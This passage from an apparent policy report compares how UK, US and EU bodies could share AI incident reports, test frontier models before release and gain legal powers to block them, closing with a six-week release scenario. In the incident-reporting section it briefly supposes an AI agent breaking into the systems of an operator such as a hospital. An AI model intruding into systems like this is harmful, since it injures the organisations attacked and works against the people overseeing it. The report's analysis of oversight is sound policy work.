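UK AISI coordinates the international network of institutes, so it could propose a common form and a secure inbox. The British, American and European bodies might need three to six months to agree on them, and only a few staff. UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre have already studied how the methods for disclosing software flaws could be adapted to AI safeguards.

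Many incidents may already go unreported, and companies might report even fewer if a body that can fine them sees every report. Companies could instead report near-misses to the testing bodies in confidence, while still reporting serious incidents to the AI Office under the Act. The testing bodies could then share the technical lessons without naming the company.

Britain is considering a legal duty to report serious AI incidents and near-misses. Infosecurity Magazine says that the government plans to introduce it by amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, replied that the measure was still only under consideration. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that she also feared the duty might fall only on the operators of essential services, who are the likely victims, and not on AI companies.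 Operators such as hospitals can report that an AI agent broke in, but only its developer can explain what the agent was supposed to be doing.

### Speed and effect

The timings below are rough estimates, based on how long similar work has taken.

| Step | Who decides | Likely time | Extra cost | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the US testing framework | White House and three lead agencies | Weeks | Very low | Outsiders can judge the scheme |
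| Publish UK terms of access | UK government and developers | 1–2 months | Very low | Short or missed tests become visible |
| Regular CAISSI reports | Commerce Department and White House | 1–2 months | Low | The public learns about particular models |
| Minimum testing times | Testing bodies and developers | 2–4 months | Moderate | More reliable tests |
| First EU evaluation | Commission | 2–4 months | Moderate | Independent evidence; a basis for orders |
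| EU order after an evaluation | Commission | At least 2 further weeks | Moderate | Changes to a model, or its removal from the EU market |
| EU guidance on internal testing | Commission | 3–6 months | Low | Clearer duties before release |
| UK technical best practice | UK AISI with industry | 3–6 months | Moderate | Better controls, if developers adopt them |
| Shared incident channel | The three bodies | 3–6 months | Low | Earlier warnings |
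| US outside assessors and partner criteria | Defense Department and NIST | 3–6 months | Moderate | Fewer errors; clearer access |
| US centre's budget of $100 million | Congress | Probably more than 6 months | $90 million a year | More and deeper tests |

The steps that need few resources would mostly give people better information, and a developer could ignore them. They are still worth taking first because they need so little and would make later steps easier to design. The European evaluation best combines speed and effect, but it is also the step most likely to lead to a lawsuit or a dispute with the US government.

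### What needs a statute

Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 24 September 2026. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, the bill would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to evaluate risks and set enforceable standards, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. Mills gets the date of the Commission's first requests wrong, so these details about the bill may also be unreliable.

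At that rate, one continuing violation would cost at most about $91 million a year. A company with annual turnover of $40 billion takes in more than that in a single day, about $110 million. The penalty would be serious only if the board could count many violations at once or also stop the conduct.

The Senate had not scheduled a committee vote on the bill by 8 October. A week earlier, Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reported that an objection had blocked a Warner bill on AI safety, but Warner had more than one, so it may not have been this one. If Congress does not pass the bill by early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

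Warner's other main proposal, the Secure A.I. Development Act from July, would make government testing of the most advanced models mandatory, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026). PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) adds that developers would have to give the NSA a model's weights at least 21 days before release. A developer that did not comply would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available. The bill would not clearly let the government block a model that did badly in testing.

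Other proposals do include such a power. Under the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, the Commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The department could also license independent organisations to assess developers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that includes a similar power to block models and would override state AI laws. Anthropic has proposed a bill that would let the Commerce Department stop a model. It would apply only when at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*.

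The FRONTIER Act was still changing in late November. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold for systemic risk. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the bill's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, now wants to let states keep stricter laws, but has not released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

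Democrats will control both houses from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. Even with every Democrat in favour, supporters would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and up to 11 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes openings for bipartisan laws but calls their scope and timing uncertain.

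Support for action extends beyond the Democratic Party. Lau and colleagues note that a group of business leaders wants mandatory incident reports and a government power to halt catastrophically risky models. But Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (4 December 2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas could become law. A statute creating a new board by mid-2027 is possible but unlikely, and the board would then need months to hire staff and write its rules.

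Britain is no closer to such a law. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator. Such a bill could let UK AISI demand access, or give that power to a separate regulator that used the institute's results. The second option would protect the institute's working relationship with developers but would require creating another body.

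The government's October plans contained neither option. Polo told ITPro that they included "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". Narayan has kept the possibility open, saying that Britain would work with its allies but go further than them where public safety required it, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was already in the House of Lords in October, so amending it would be the quickest way to impose a narrow duty, such as reporting incidents.

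### A release in six weeks

Suppose an American developer announces that it will release a model worldwide in six weeks, on day 42. The developer gives the model the highest rating for hacking ability on its own scale. It has signed the European Code of Practice, has agreements with UK AISI and CAISI, and agrees to take part in the American scheme. Each body acts as fast as it reasonably can under the rules of December 2026.

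| Week | EU AI Office | UK AISI | US agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks the company's safety framework; sends questions | Gets access and prepares its range | The NSA judges whether the model is covered; access begins |
| 2–3 | Receives first answers; starts an evaluation, if the Act allows one | Runs hacking and safeguard tests | The NSA and CAISSI test the model |
| 4 | Announces any ordinary measure by the end of the week | Reports weaknesses to the company and ministers | Report weaknesses and help to choose trusted partners |
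| 5 | Considers the company's response | Retests fixes | Partners start to repair their systems |
| 6 | An order could take effect; the model report is due | The National Cyber Security Centre can warn organisations | Testing can continue until release, if the company agrees |

Under the American scheme, how long the government can test the model depends on when partners get it. If they receive it on day 42 with everyone else, the government can have the full 30 days as long as its access starts by day 12. If they receive it on day 28, which gives them two weeks to repair their systems, the government has at most four weeks. Longer testing leaves partners less time for repairs, unless the company starts earlier or delays the release.

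UK AISI could finish a useful set of tests by week 4 because it already has a cyber range. The tests could be delayed if the US government asked the developer to wait for the American review before sharing the model. If UK AISI got the model only after four weeks, there would be time for some hacking runs but little for fixes.

The European timetable is the least certain. The Office would need its evidence for an ordinary order by the end of week 4 because of the ten-day reply period, and nobody has tried to complete a European evaluation in under a month. Whether the Office may act on this model before release is also unresolved. If the narrow reading of the Act is right, the Office could spend the six weeks asking about the company's general safety practices and its older models, but could not act against the new model until day 42.

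Neither UK AISI nor CAISI could stop the release. They could only give the company reasons to delay it or give ministers and officials reasons to ask for a delay.

The US government could use export restrictions to keep the model from foreign customers, as it did with Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June. It could act before day 42, but the model would still go on sale in the United States. The Commission could try to keep the model off the EU market with an urgent interim order, which could avoid the ten-day wait. The Commission would need evidence of both an urgent risk and a breach of the Act. The company's own rating would help to prove the risk but not the breach, because strong safeguards might make the release acceptable. The Commission's case would be much stronger if the company's framework required particular safeguards for a model with that rating and the company released the model without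 them.

In the American part of this case, the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce secretary suspend the company's work if the tests showed an imminent catastrophic risk. Warner's July bill would instead require the company to hand over the model's weights by day 21, and the company could still release the model three weeks later.
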